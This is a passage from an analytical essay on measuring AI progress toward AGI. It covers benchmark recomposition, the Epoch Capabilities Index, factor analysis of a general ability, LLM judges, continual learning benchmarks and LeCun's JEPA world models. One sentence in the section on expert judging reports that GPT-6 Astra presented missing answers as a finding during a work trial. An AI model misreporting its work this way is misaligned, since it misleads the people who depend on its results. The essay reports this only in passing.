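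Giving every model the same extra training before a test also changes what the test measures. A customer who wants to use a model as it is should care about its score without that training. In Chollet's terms, the method equalizes only the last part of each model's experience, not the trillions of tokens before it. Chollet wants to know which model can learn from three examples, but this method shows which will be best after thousands.

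Benchmark rankings are less reliable when models have similar scores. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) found that certain questions consistently favor one family of models over another. The pattern held across models from different owners, so it wasn't just noise. A benchmark with more of those questions gives that family an advantage. This doesn't always change the ranking, and on WinoGrande, one of the benchmarks studied, nearly tied models didn't switch places unusually often.

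### Fixing the procedure instead of the tasks

The rebuilt ImageNet test is also a problem for step 2. Recht and colleagues kept the procedure for making the test but used different images, and they still reproduced the main conclusion. Similarly, nobody expects a pollster to call the same thousand people for every poll.

Competitions can follow this model. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard*, favor contests partly because questions in a static test can leak. In a contest, every entrant can face new tasks at the same time. Organizers can't repeat a contest under the same conditions, because its tasks are no longer new, but they can create new tasks in the same way and hold another.

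A more radical idea is a test that adapts to the models. Testers collect examples that the current best model gets wrong, developers train on them, and the cycle repeats. This should keep the test hard, but Hardt's group proved that progress under such a scheme can stall after a few rounds, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Scores from different years are also difficult to compare, because the test changes to target the latest model's failures.

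So step 2 is too strict. Other people can repeat a comparison with new tasks if the testers follow the same procedure and the tasks are about equally hard. Matching the difficulty is hard, as the 11-point drop on ImageNet shows, and this is a problem for Ng's proposal to let a judge invent the job.

### Merging many benchmarks into one scale

Combining many benchmarks makes the result depend less on the choice of any one, but the obvious ways of combining them can give strange results. Suppose a tester averages each model's rank on three benchmarks. Model A beats model B on the first two and loses on the third, so A wins overall, with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Now the tester adds models C and D, which lose to B on every benchmark and to A on the first two, but beat A on the third. A falls to fourth on that benchmark and its average rank becomes 2. B's average stays at 1.67, so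 B now wins, although neither A nor B has changed.

Hardt's essay compares a collection of benchmarks to an election in which each benchmark is a voter ranking AI models. The more the benchmarks disagree, the more the result depends on models that have no chance of winning. Broad collections of tests are therefore the most sensitive to irrelevant changes.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses scores rather than ranks. It covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, and estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

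$$s_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability (its value on the index), $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise with capability. This is item response theory with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, assumes that a model's score stays near zero while the benchmark is too hard, then rises roughly in a straight line with capability until the benchmark becomes too easy.

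The index can compare models that never took the same test. To illustrate with invented numbers, let $\alpha_b$ be 0.1 for every benchmark. An old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, so its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and we set both to 100. A newer model scores 88% on that benchmark, which makes its capability 120. It also scores 50% on a harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 120. The latest model scores 88% on the harder benchmark, which makes its capability 140. The oldest and latest models have no test in common, but the middle model links them because it shares a test with each. Epoch AI needs such links because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to its *Interpreting ECI*.

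In November 2026, Epoch's newsletter reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from the previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. The table shows the scores that models at those two levels would get on three imaginary benchmarks, assuming the same invented slope.

| Benchmark difficulty | Expected score at 169 | Expected score at 174 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 130 | 98% | 99% |
| 165 | 60% | 71% |
| 200 | 4% | 7% |

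The five points would show clearly on the middle benchmark and barely on the other two. Real results vary just as much from test to test. At its medium reasoning setting, GPT-5 mini, an earlier model, has an index value of about 142 and scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath.

Five points are harder to interpret in general. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the steps from 85 to 100 and from 115 to 130 are the same number of points but not necessarily the same increase in intelligence. The size of a step on the index comes from the statistical model. If we stretched the top of the scale and adjusted each benchmark's curve to match, the new scale would fit the same scores and rank the models in the same order, but the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra would be larger.

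This matters for claims about the pace of progress. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and Fable 5.2 arrived about two months after GPT-6 Astra, so its five-point gain was roughly twice the trend. Epoch could reply that the logistic curve isn't arbitrary if it fits better than a bent one. Testing that would require many scores across the whole range of each benchmark, and there is no obvious reason why tests of chess, science and coding should all have curves of the same shape. Until someone settles this, the index is better evidence that Fable 5.2 outperforms GPT-6 Astra on these benchmarks than that progress has sped up.

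### Does one general ability explain the scores?

The index gives each model a single number, which is only a fair summary if models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Psychologists noticed long ago that people's test scores behave like this, and some of them concluded that a general mental ability, called *g*, lies behind the scores. They study the question with factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden abilities that could explain many scores:

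$$x = Lf + e$$

For each person or model, $x$ is the list of test scores, $f$ is the much shorter list of hidden abilities (the factors), and $e$ is error. The matrix $L$ records how strongly each ability is linked to each test. If a single factor is strongly linked to all the tests and explains most of the variation in scores, that is evidence of a general ability.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reviews three earlier studies that applied such methods to LLMs and adds a larger one. Burnell and three co-authors did the first in 2023, and Ilić and Gignac did another in 2024. Ruan and co-authors (2024) and Zhang and colleagues used principal component analysis, a related method that doesn't separate out error.

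| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation from the largest factor or component |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Burnell and co-authors | 29 | 34 tasks | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | A public leaderboard's tests | 66% |
| Ruan and co-authors | 77 | 7 benchmarks | About 80% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 short reasoning and language tasks | 72% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 61 | 24 benchmarks | 70%, or 86% after equal preparation |

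The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because some methods count only the variation that the tests share. The study by Burnell and co-authors also covered few models, and its statistical fit was poor. Still, a single factor usually explains most of the variation. Ilić and Gignac call the one they found "artificial general ability".

Kearns objects that this factor mostly reflects model size. In a group of schoolchildren aged 5 to 15, vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed rise together, and a factor analysis would find one dominant factor that is largely age. It wouldn't follow that running and arithmetic draw on the same ability. Similarly, the models Zhang and colleagues tested range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the largest component in the results rises with the computation used in training.

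To separate size from ability, Kearns built a statistical model in which an AI model's size contributes to its hidden abilities, which in turn produce its scores. An S-shaped curve links ability to scores, since a score can't rise above 100%. Three factors replaced the dominant general factor, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first is strongest on simple tasks such as counting objects, the second on tasks such as spotting sarcasm, and the third on keeping track of objects as they change places. They appear in that order as AI models get bigger. Kearns concludes that the general factor was a proxy for size.

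The thesis contains evidence against this conclusion. Kearns also tried the S-shaped curve without size and found nearly the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So the curve, rather than the allowance for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from each task separately, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. On average, the new model predicted scores on unseen tasks better than Ruan and co-authors' method, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

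Size therefore explains part of the pattern, but apparently not all of it, though the number of parameters may understate the effect of scale, because a small model trained on a lot of text can beat a larger one trained on less. An explanation based on size is also compatible with one based on general ability. Older children are better at both vocabulary and arithmetic, and if bigger models really are better at nearly everything, that is what supporters of scaling predicted. But the studies can't show that a single mechanism inside the models produces the improvement.

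Shared training could produce the same pattern. A company with a large budget can prepare its models for every popular benchmark, and the scores will rise together without any general ability. The results from Zhang and colleagues are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. If unequal practice created the common factor, equal practice should have weakened it, but the factor grew from 70% to 86%. Their benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice, though, so part of what the models share could be skill at that format.

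The samples can also contain many near-copies, because anyone can upload a slightly modified version of an existing open model to a public leaderboard. Thousands of near-copies can make a pattern look better supported than it is. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591 to remove redundant ones, while Kearns kept 4,395.

For AGI, the biggest limitation is that factor analysis works only on differences between models. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage in the ten-domain assessment. If every model scores zero on a test, the test can't correlate with anything, so it has no effect on the factors. One factor could explain almost all the differences between models while all of them lacked an ability that people have. The Epoch index has the same limitation, because a benchmark that every model fails would get a very high difficulty. We can use these methods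 to measure whether models are improving broadly on the abilities we test, but not to check whether the tests cover everything that AGI needs.

### Evidence from inside a company

Some evidence of progress comes from sources other than test scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, draws on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

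Unlike public benchmarks, a company's internal data can reveal why its scores rose. The company may have hired more people, bought more computers or had AI do the work, and someone with access to its records may be able to tell these causes apart. METR could also check Anthropic's own account, and said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

The public can't repeat the assessment, which is an obvious weakness. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up. Under step 4, evidence is either repeatable or not, but this case falls in between. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's work, much as a second accounting firm can audit the same books. Investors rely on audited accounts without seeing every invoice, partly because auditors follow common rules and lose business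 if they are caught lying. AI evaluation has far fewer such rules and penalties so far, and a company that controls access can choose who checks its claims.

The assessment is also less independent of benchmarks than it might seem, because METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, the kind benchmarks measure best. The estimate could be right even if progress on open-ended work were much slower. And a company can improve its models quickly without making them more general.

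### When experts judge the results

Expert judgment is the natural choice for work with no single right answer. Nguyen values benchmarks for removing the ambiguity of human judgment, but experts can be consistent when they grade many answers by the same rubric. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests linguistic and literary analysis, compared human graders with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both ranked the models in almost the same order, and rewording the questions made little difference.

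The two rankings had a Kendall's W of 0.994, where 1 means they are identical. With only two rankings, W is 0 if they are exact opposites and averages 0.5 if they are unrelated, so a middling value shows less agreement than it might seem to. A Qwen model used as a grader reached 0.909 with the human graders, and it ranked some models much higher or lower than they did.

As with ImageNet, the ranking of models stays reliable, and graders who disagree about individual answers can still agree on which model is better overall. The low early agreement among raters in Anthropic's TASTE test was about single pairs of proposals. Averaging many judgments removes random disagreement but not a bias that all the graders share, such as a preference for long answers.

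Testers increasingly use LLMs as judges because experts are expensive. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared such judges on three benchmarks, and only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the top three on all of them. On a harder benchmark, most judges were also more likely to change their verdict when the same two answers appeared in the opposite order.

Hardt's essay raises the deeper worry that models may become better than the people who evaluate them. LLM judges favor their own answers, and testers can correct for this by comparing some of the verdicts with human ones. But when the judge is no better than the model it judges, even the best correction at most halves the number of human verdicts the testers need. Mathematics is a partial exception, because computers can check proofs.

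The argument for benchmarks is largely right in this case. Experts who grade fixed questions by a fixed rubric are running a benchmark, and their verdicts are harder to repeat without the fixed questions and rubric. Free-form judgment is still useful for finding faults that nobody thought to test for, such as GPT-6 Astra presenting missing answers as a finding in Epoch's work trial. A tester can then build a repeatable test for that fault.

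### Looking at how a system reaches its answer

Block's lookup machine shows that good answers don't guarantee intelligence, which is a reason to look at how a system produces them. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (Kim and Kim, 2026) describes the limits of the evidence testers already collect. A model's written reasoning may have little connection to how it made its decision. Checking each step shows whether the reasoning is valid, but not whether the model would change its answer if the evidence changed. The number of attempts or tokens shows how much computation the model used, but not whether it reasoned better or just searched more.

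Kim and Kim propose changing the problem in a controlled way and recording how the model's behavior changes. In the ARC puzzle where closed outlines fill with yellow, a tester could move the outlines or make them blue. The rule is the same, so the model should still fill the closed ones. The tester could then change the examples so that only the largest shape gets filled, and the model's answer should change to match. A model that has learned the rule should pass both tests, while one that relies on surface features may fail either.

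They suggest a similar test within a single problem. After the model proposes a rule, the tester supplies an example that contradicts one part of it. If the model corrects that part, it has probably used the evidence. A model that keeps guessing until a rule works could reach the same final answer, so the tester has to limit the number of attempts.

This improves on counting correct answers, but it supports step 3 because the tests have fixed tasks and scoring. Mirzadeh and colleagues already did something similar by changing the numbers in math problems. Kim and Kim also accept that such tests don't reveal a system's internal mechanism, since different mechanisms can respond to a change in the same way.

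In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) reject performance tests as a basis for claims about general intelligence. They argue that any score reflects both a system's capacity and its exposure to the material, and that no better test can separate the two. They propose examining how the system is built instead, and list five components, including a shared representation of different senses and a body of knowledge that the system can revise without retraining.

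Subasioglu and Subasioglu object too strongly to scores. Private tasks and equal preparation can reduce the effect of exposure, though they can't remove it. For example, rankings came to agree after equal preparation. The two also cite low single-digit scores on ARC-AGI-2 as evidence that benchmark success doesn't carry over to puzzles built to resist memorization, but LLM-based systems have since passed 90% on that test.

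Subasioglu and Subasioglu's proposal is the best counterexample to step 4. One person could inspect a system for the five components, and another could repeat the inspection, without either of them giving the system a task. But this requires access that companies rarely grant, and it measures progress only if AGI needs those components. Subasioglu and Subasioglu derive them from human cognition and leave open whether a system with all five would be truly intelligent. To find out whether AGI needs them, researchers would have to build systems with and without the components and compare what the systems can do, which again requires performance tests.

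Inspecting a trained network is also much harder than reading a design. Researchers try to trace which parts of the network produce a given behavior, but Nguyen warns that several explanations often fit the same behavior equally well. An explanation that someone invents after seeing the behavior is weak evidence, though it becomes stronger if it correctly predicts what happens when a researcher changes the part it identifies.

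We can sometimes tell from a model's design what it can't do, without running a benchmark. If its parameters never change after release, it can't store anything it learns from a user in them. We would still need to test whether notes and other outside storage can make up for this limit.

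## Whether AGI must keep learning after training

Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge and skill from experience after the main training. People do it in every job. A new bookkeeper makes mistakes in the first week, but by the third month has stopped making most of them and works faster. An LLM with fixed weights (another name for parameters) can't improve in quite this way, and some researchers see this as the main reason AGI would need a new design.

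### What changes when a model learns

Suppose the bookkeeper is an AI agent, and its manager says that one client's fuel receipts count as travel. The simplest way for the agent to use this correction is to learn in context. The correction is added to the text the model is processing, called its context, which the network uses to produce each new token. The agent files the next fuel receipt correctly, although its weights have not changed. It loses the correction when the session ends or when the harness removes it to make room for new text.

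The agent could also write the rule in a file. The next week, the harness would put the file into the context, and the model would read it as if for the first time. The file can last for years, but it helps only if the harness retrieves it at the right moment and the model applies the rule.

Periodic retraining does change the weights. The developer collects new data, trains a new version, and releases it to every customer, perhaps months later. One client's fuel receipts probably won't be in that data, and the client might not want them to be.

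The last option is to update the model's weights during use. Software turns the correction into a training example and adjusts the network soon afterward. The correction then takes up no room in the context and lasts until a later update overwrites it.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, covers all these cases with one formula:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

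Here $\theta_n$ is the weights, $s_n$ is whatever the harness stores outside them, $e_n$ is the new experience, and $U_n$ is the procedure that updates $\theta_n$ and $s_n$. An agent that keeps notes changes $s$ but not $\theta$. This is continual learning under the benchmark's definition, so today's agents already do it by that standard, though how well they do it is still an open question.

### Why new training can erase old skills

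Updating a network's weights after training can damage what it already knows. A network with only two weights shows why. Its output is $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and both weights start at 1. Its one skill is to answer 2 when the input is (1, 1).

Now we train it to answer 3 when the input is (1, 0). The second input is zero, so $w_2$ doesn't affect the error, and training changes only $w_1$, from 1 to 3. The network has learned the new skill, but it now answers 4 to the old question, because 3 + 1 = 4.

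The network could have learned both skills, since the weights 3 and −1 answer both questions correctly. Training on the new example alone did not steer the network toward these weights, but including the old example would have.

Researchers have known since 1989 that neural networks can lose earlier skills when they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning Exam* lists the main remedies, which include replaying old examples, discouraging changes to weights that matter for earlier skills, and adding new parameters for new tasks. Retraining on a full mixture of old and new data also works, but it is far too expensive to repeat after every correction.

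The damage can be severe in language models. Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta, in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), taught a small model new facts and retested it on general knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% when they updated all the weights, and by 71% with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights. When they instead used a network with a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots that were unusually active on the new facts, the model learned the facts equally well and its general knowledge score fell by 11%.

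### The argument from fixed weights

The case for a new design goes roughly like this:

1. A general intelligence gets better at a job by doing it.
2. Deployed LLMs have fixed weights.
3. Notes and long contexts can't replace changed weights.
4. So AGI needs a new design.

Dwarkesh Patel defended most of this in an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), after spending more than a hundred hours building LLM tools for his production work. The models did simple tasks like picking clips from a transcript at about "5/10", and did not improve. When he rewrote a model's bad paragraphs during a session, its suggestions came closer to his taste, but that improvement was lost when the session ended. His human editors had become very good by noticing many small things over time.

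Patel argues for premise 3 with an analogy to teaching the saxophone. A student tries once, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. However good the notes get, no student will ever succeed. Patel thought summaries of an AI's past sessions would fail in the same way outside text-heavy fields like software. Even in software, Claude Code sometimes undid an optimization because the summary left out the reason for it.

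Dwarkesh Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he added that AI companies were paying to train models on skills such as using Excel and web browsers. He argued that this would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job. But the training could still be worthwhile, because teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools, but replies that most jobs depend on skills specific to one company. For example, a biologist may have to tell whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, based on how a particular lab prepares its slides.

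Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, accept less of the argument than Patel, with whom they are often grouped. They want agents to have one long stream of experience instead of short conversations. A health agent, for example, could follow someone's sleep and exercise for months and adjust its advice. It would learn from measured results such as resting heart rate, because an agent that learns only from human ratings can't discover strategies that the raters underrate.

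Their main evidence is AlphaProof, a theorem prover that started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by trial and error. This is a good reason to train on experience as well as human text. But most of that experience came before anyone used the system on competition problems, so AlphaProof doesn't show that learning has to continue after release.

Silver and Sutton don't assert premise 3 at all. In a footnote, they say that an agent may adapt by any means, including by updating its weights or in context. They also think today's technology is a powerful enough foundation if developers choose the right algorithms. (Sutton has been much harder on LLMs elsewhere, as in the podcast interview described earlier.)

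Premise 2 is true of most products because developers choose to keep the weights fixed, not because the network requires it. One fixed copy can serve millions of customers, and developers can test it before release. If the weights changed with use, information learned from one customer could leak to another, and earlier safety tests might no longer apply. Developers could prevent the leak by giving each customer a small set of extra weights, but this would require more money and testing.

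Premise 1 is plausible for most definitions of AGI, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero for long-term memory storage. Neither point shows that memory is the main limit on models in most work. A comment below Patel's essay noted that the agents of 2025 often did worse than people on programming tasks of about three hours. Tasks that short leave little time to learn on the job, so the agents were failing for other reasons, such as getting confused.

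### A worker with perfect notes

We can test premise 3 by imagining a worker who wakes up every morning with the same brain as on the first day of the job. The worker's memory works normally during the day, but the day's memories disappear overnight. What remains is a notebook in which the worker has accurately recorded whatever seemed useful.

This is stranger than real amnesia, because our worker wouldn't improve from one day to the next even with practice. Henry Molaison, who could no longer form conscious memories after brain surgery in 1953, still got better from day to day at tracing a star in a mirror, although he didn't remember practicing.

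An experienced payroll clerk in this condition could probably learn to run payroll at a new company. The clerk already knows how payroll works and could keep the new details, such as who is on leave and which manager approves overtime, in a notebook. A lawyer could take over a long case by reading the file each morning. This would be slow, but lawyers already do something like it.

The worker could not learn the saxophone from scratch. They also could not become an interpreter in a new language, because nobody can look up every word at the speed of speech. They could not learn to read X-rays either, since much of that skill is perceptual and radiologists can't fully put it into words.

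Patel's video editor is somewhere in between. A note that Patel likes fast cuts isn't much use, but a notebook can also hold fifty old clips with his corrections to each. Someone who studied them every morning might edit quite well within a few hours.

So premise 3 is false for many jobs, but the argument doesn't need it to hold for all of them. If AGI has to cover roughly the full range of human abilities, the argument needs only a few jobs that people can learn but notes can't teach. It then depends on whether an LLM with notes has the same limits as our worker, and in some ways the LLM doesn't. It can read fifty annotated examples in seconds. It also starts with far more skill than Patel's saxophone students, so notes often work for it, much as a professional saxophonist can simply be told that this band plays the second verse slowly.

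An agent's notes can also contain programs. For the macrophage problem, an agent could train a small image classifier on that lab's slides and save it as a file, without changing its own weights. Patel's objection that nobody wants to build a training pipeline for every small part of a job gets weaker as agents become able to build the pipelines themselves.

The harder limit for an LLM is probably how much experience fits in its context. If an hour of work produces 10,000 tokens, a context of a million tokens fills up in two and a half working weeks. After that, the harness has to summarize or select, and it may discard details that turn out to matter a year later. Someone who learns by practice doesn't have to choose so explicitly what to keep.

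### Measuring improvement over many related tasks

An agent that scores high on a series of tasks may have learned along the way, or it may have been good at them from the start. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these by running each agent twice, once keeping its experience from task to task and once starting fresh on every task.

One of the six series consists of 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The table names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars elsewhere. The agent gets up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction of those queries it leaves unused. An agent that remembers how the database works should need fewer queries on later questions. Halfway through, the tables get new names and formats, so some of what the agent learned becomes wrong.

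The measure of learning is the normalized gain:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{experienced}} - \bar{r}_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}_{\text{fresh}}}$$

If an agent saves 40% of its queries when it starts fresh and 55% with experience, it has improved by 15 of a possible 60 percentage points, a gain of 25%. The best system averaged about this gain over the six series. The table gives the results for two models with different kinds of memory.

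| Memory | Model | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---:|
| Full record kept in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 |
| Claude Code, which summarizes as the record grows | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 |
| Model's own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 |
| Mem0, which stores and retrieves memories automatically | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 |
| Full record kept in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 |
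| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 |
| Model's own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping everything in context beats dedicated memory systems. The full record did beat notes and playbooks, but Mem0 did as well by this measure. The comparison also favors the full record because each series has only tens of tasks, while an agent working for a year couldn't keep everything in context.

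The losses from note-taking give some support to Patel's worry that summaries leave out what matters. But some failures had nothing to do with storage. In a series about disease outbreaks, the best system learned almost nothing even with the whole record in its context. Chance correlations seem to have misled it. Agents also tended to stick with early mistakes after feedback had shown that they were wrong. Moving a mistaken belief from the context into the weights wouldn't correct it.

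A gain of 25% is hard to interpret because the maximum is the best possible reward, not the reward a person would get. Newer models may also do better. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison on five series of 100 tasks each. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) extends the idea to machine-learning research, where an agent might use what it learned in one project to get a better start on the next.

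*Continual Learning Exam* tests agents on work that is closer to a job. Experts from 12 fields wrote 120 assignments, each with five levels that build on one another. In one assignment, a chip engineer reviews the fixes made to a processor design, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts a fix to an older version, gets security approval, and writes a notice for customers. All the agents had frozen weights but could keep notes. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels when it got feedback and a second try, and finished all five levels in 23.3% of the assignments.

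These numbers are weak evidence about learning. An agent has to pass each level to reach the next, and levels it never reaches count as failures. An agent with a constant 76% chance of passing each level it attempts would complete about 47% of all levels without improving. Levels average about 27 items, and failing one item fails the level, so an agent that got each item right 99% of the time would pass only about 76% of the levels it attempted, if its errors were independent. The benchmark's paper says that isolating the effect of retained knowledge would take a separate run in which the agent's memory is reset before each assignment.

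The same six models passed 28.2% of levels on average in a harness called Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in one called OpenClaw. We can't tell how much of the gap came from better memory, but software outside the network clearly made a large difference to how well an agent handled a series of connected tasks. It also made a difference on ARC-AGI-3, where keeping a model's earlier reasoning raised its score.

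### Changing the weights of existing models

Even if notes are inadequate, step 4 doesn't follow from the first three, because developers could keep the design and let the weights change. Some systems already do this for one problem at a time. AlphaProof trained on variations of olympiad problems during the contest, and some ARC contest entries adjusted their weights before answering each puzzle. The system can go back to its original weights afterward, which avoids the forgetting problem but also means that this isn't continual learning.

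Arnuv Tandon and colleagues tried a more general version in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025). Their model is a fairly standard LLM that can look back only over recent text. As it reads, it keeps training itself to predict the next token, so its weights retain some information from older text. A model with 3 billion parameters made as good use of longer texts as one that could look back over the whole text, and at 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times as fast. But it was much worse at finding a specific detail in a long text. Weights seem better suited to storing the gist of experience than details such as a client's invoice number, so a system that learns a job would probably need notes as well.

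In an ordinary LLM, the context changes with every token, but the weights stay fixed after training. *Nested Learning* (2025) proposes a design called Hope, which adds memory blocks that update at different rates. A fast block can adapt to the current conversation while a slower one keeps what has stayed useful for longer, and new information is less likely to overwrite the slower block. The paper reports better continual learning and better use of long texts than existing designs, with competitive results on ordinary language tasks. The models were small by commercial standards, so we don't know whether these results would hold for a leading model.

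These results favor adding to existing designs rather than replacing them. Tandon and colleagues mainly changed how the model trains, and Lin and colleagues added a memory bank to an ordinary LLM. Even Hope, the biggest departure of the three, is a neural network that predicts text. However, none of these experiments had a model learn a job over several months, and remembering facts from a passage is much easier than developing an editor's judgment. The comment on Patel's essay suggests that the remaining gap might be that models learn less than people do from each piece of feedback and are worse at judging their own work. Both are differences of degree, so better training alone might fix them, but nobody has shown that it does.

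### Why Patel changed his forecast

In December 2025, Patel doubted that companies would first automate AI research and then have the automated researchers solve continual learning. He called it "super implausible" that systems without a child's ability to learn would find the algorithm for AGI. He thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

By November 2026 he had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is mathematics, where a model had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He argues that AI research suits current models even better, because a company mostly needs methods that measurably work and can do without new theory. He also cites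 METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, and Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest users' daily use of coding agents rose from about $1,000 to over $7,000 in one summer, though these figures don't show how much the researchers gained from the agents.

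Patel still does not think notes are good enough. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems "but it can't be my video editor." But he no longer assumes that an AI has to be able to learn on the job before it can help invent a system that does. If he is right, AGI could need a new design and still arrive soon, because existing systems would do much of the design work.

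In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) agrees that models will soon be superhuman at some of the engineering, and that this will make experiments much easier. But he doesn't expect this to make the models "dramatically different in nature."

Much of this disagreement depends on whether learning on the job can be measured with a score that automated researchers can improve. Patel suggests measuring how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, and Asawa and colleagues' gain metric is another candidate. But a system could get very good at answering 40 questions about a database and still not become a good editor after six months with the same employer. Testing whether it does takes six months per attempt, and automated researchers can't speed that up much unless a shorter test predicts the result.

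## Whether language models are the wrong basis for AGI

An LLM that learned on the job might still never become an AGI if text prediction is the wrong foundation. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun considers LLMs a dead end and left Meta to build world models at his startup, AMI Labs, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). François Chollet and his colleagues argue more narrowly that reasoning models do well only where they already have plenty of knowledge and a way to check their answers. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her co-authors make the broadest claim, that no method could learn human-like behavior from data in a practical amount of time.

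### Why LeCun wants AI to predict less

A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict what will follow from events and actions. LeCun's argument for building AI around one is roughly:

1. To act well in the physical world, a system has to predict what its actions will do.
2. Text contains too little information to teach this, so the system has to learn from video and other sensor data.
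3. LLMs learn by predicting every token, and this method works badly on sensor data.
4. So AI for the physical world needs a different design.

The reason for step 3 is that a language model can assign a probability to each of the 100,000 or so tokens that might come next, but nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video. Most of the differences between those frames also don't matter, so a model that has to predict how every leaf on a tree will move wastes much of its capacity. *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026), a statement by the startup AMI Labs, proposes models that ignore unpredictable details and predict an abstract summary of the scene.

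LeCun accepts that next-word prediction works well for coding and mathematics, where sequences are more predictable. In a talk in Seoul, covered in IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere. (The teenager has also spent about sixteen years watching how things move, so those hours are only the last part of the training.)

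Step 2 has a mixed record. In a 2022 podcast interview, LeCun predicted that even a vastly more powerful text model would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because nobody writes this down. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. Text evidently contains more about the physical world than he expected, at least about facts that people can put into words. It may not be enough for learning physical skills, such as catching a falling cup.

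### How a joint-embedding predictive architecture learns and plans

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which has two neural networks. The encoder turns images or video into lists of numbers, called representations. The predictor estimates the representation of a missing part of the image or video, and neither network has to produce a picture.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained an encoder with about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. The training software hides parts of a video, and the encoder represents what is left. The predictor then has to guess the representations of the hidden parts. A slowly updated copy of the encoder processes the whole video and supplies the right answers. In simplified form, training minimizes

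$$\lVert P(E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \rVert_1$$

where $x$ is the video with parts hidden, $y$ is the full video, $E$ is the encoder, $P$ is the predictor and $\bar{E}$ is the slow copy. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences, counted only over the hidden parts. The networks could cheat by giving every video the same representation, because the predictor would then always be right. The slow copy, which training never adjusts directly, helps to prevent this.

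At this stage the model can fill gaps in a video but has learned nothing about the effects of its own actions. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm video. The predictor takes the current representation and an arm movement and predicts the next representation.

The robot can now plan from a photograph of the finished task, such as a cup in the gripper. The planner tries 800 random movements in the predictor, keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the photograph, and samples new movements similar to them. After ten rounds, the robot makes the resulting movement, takes a new picture and plans again.

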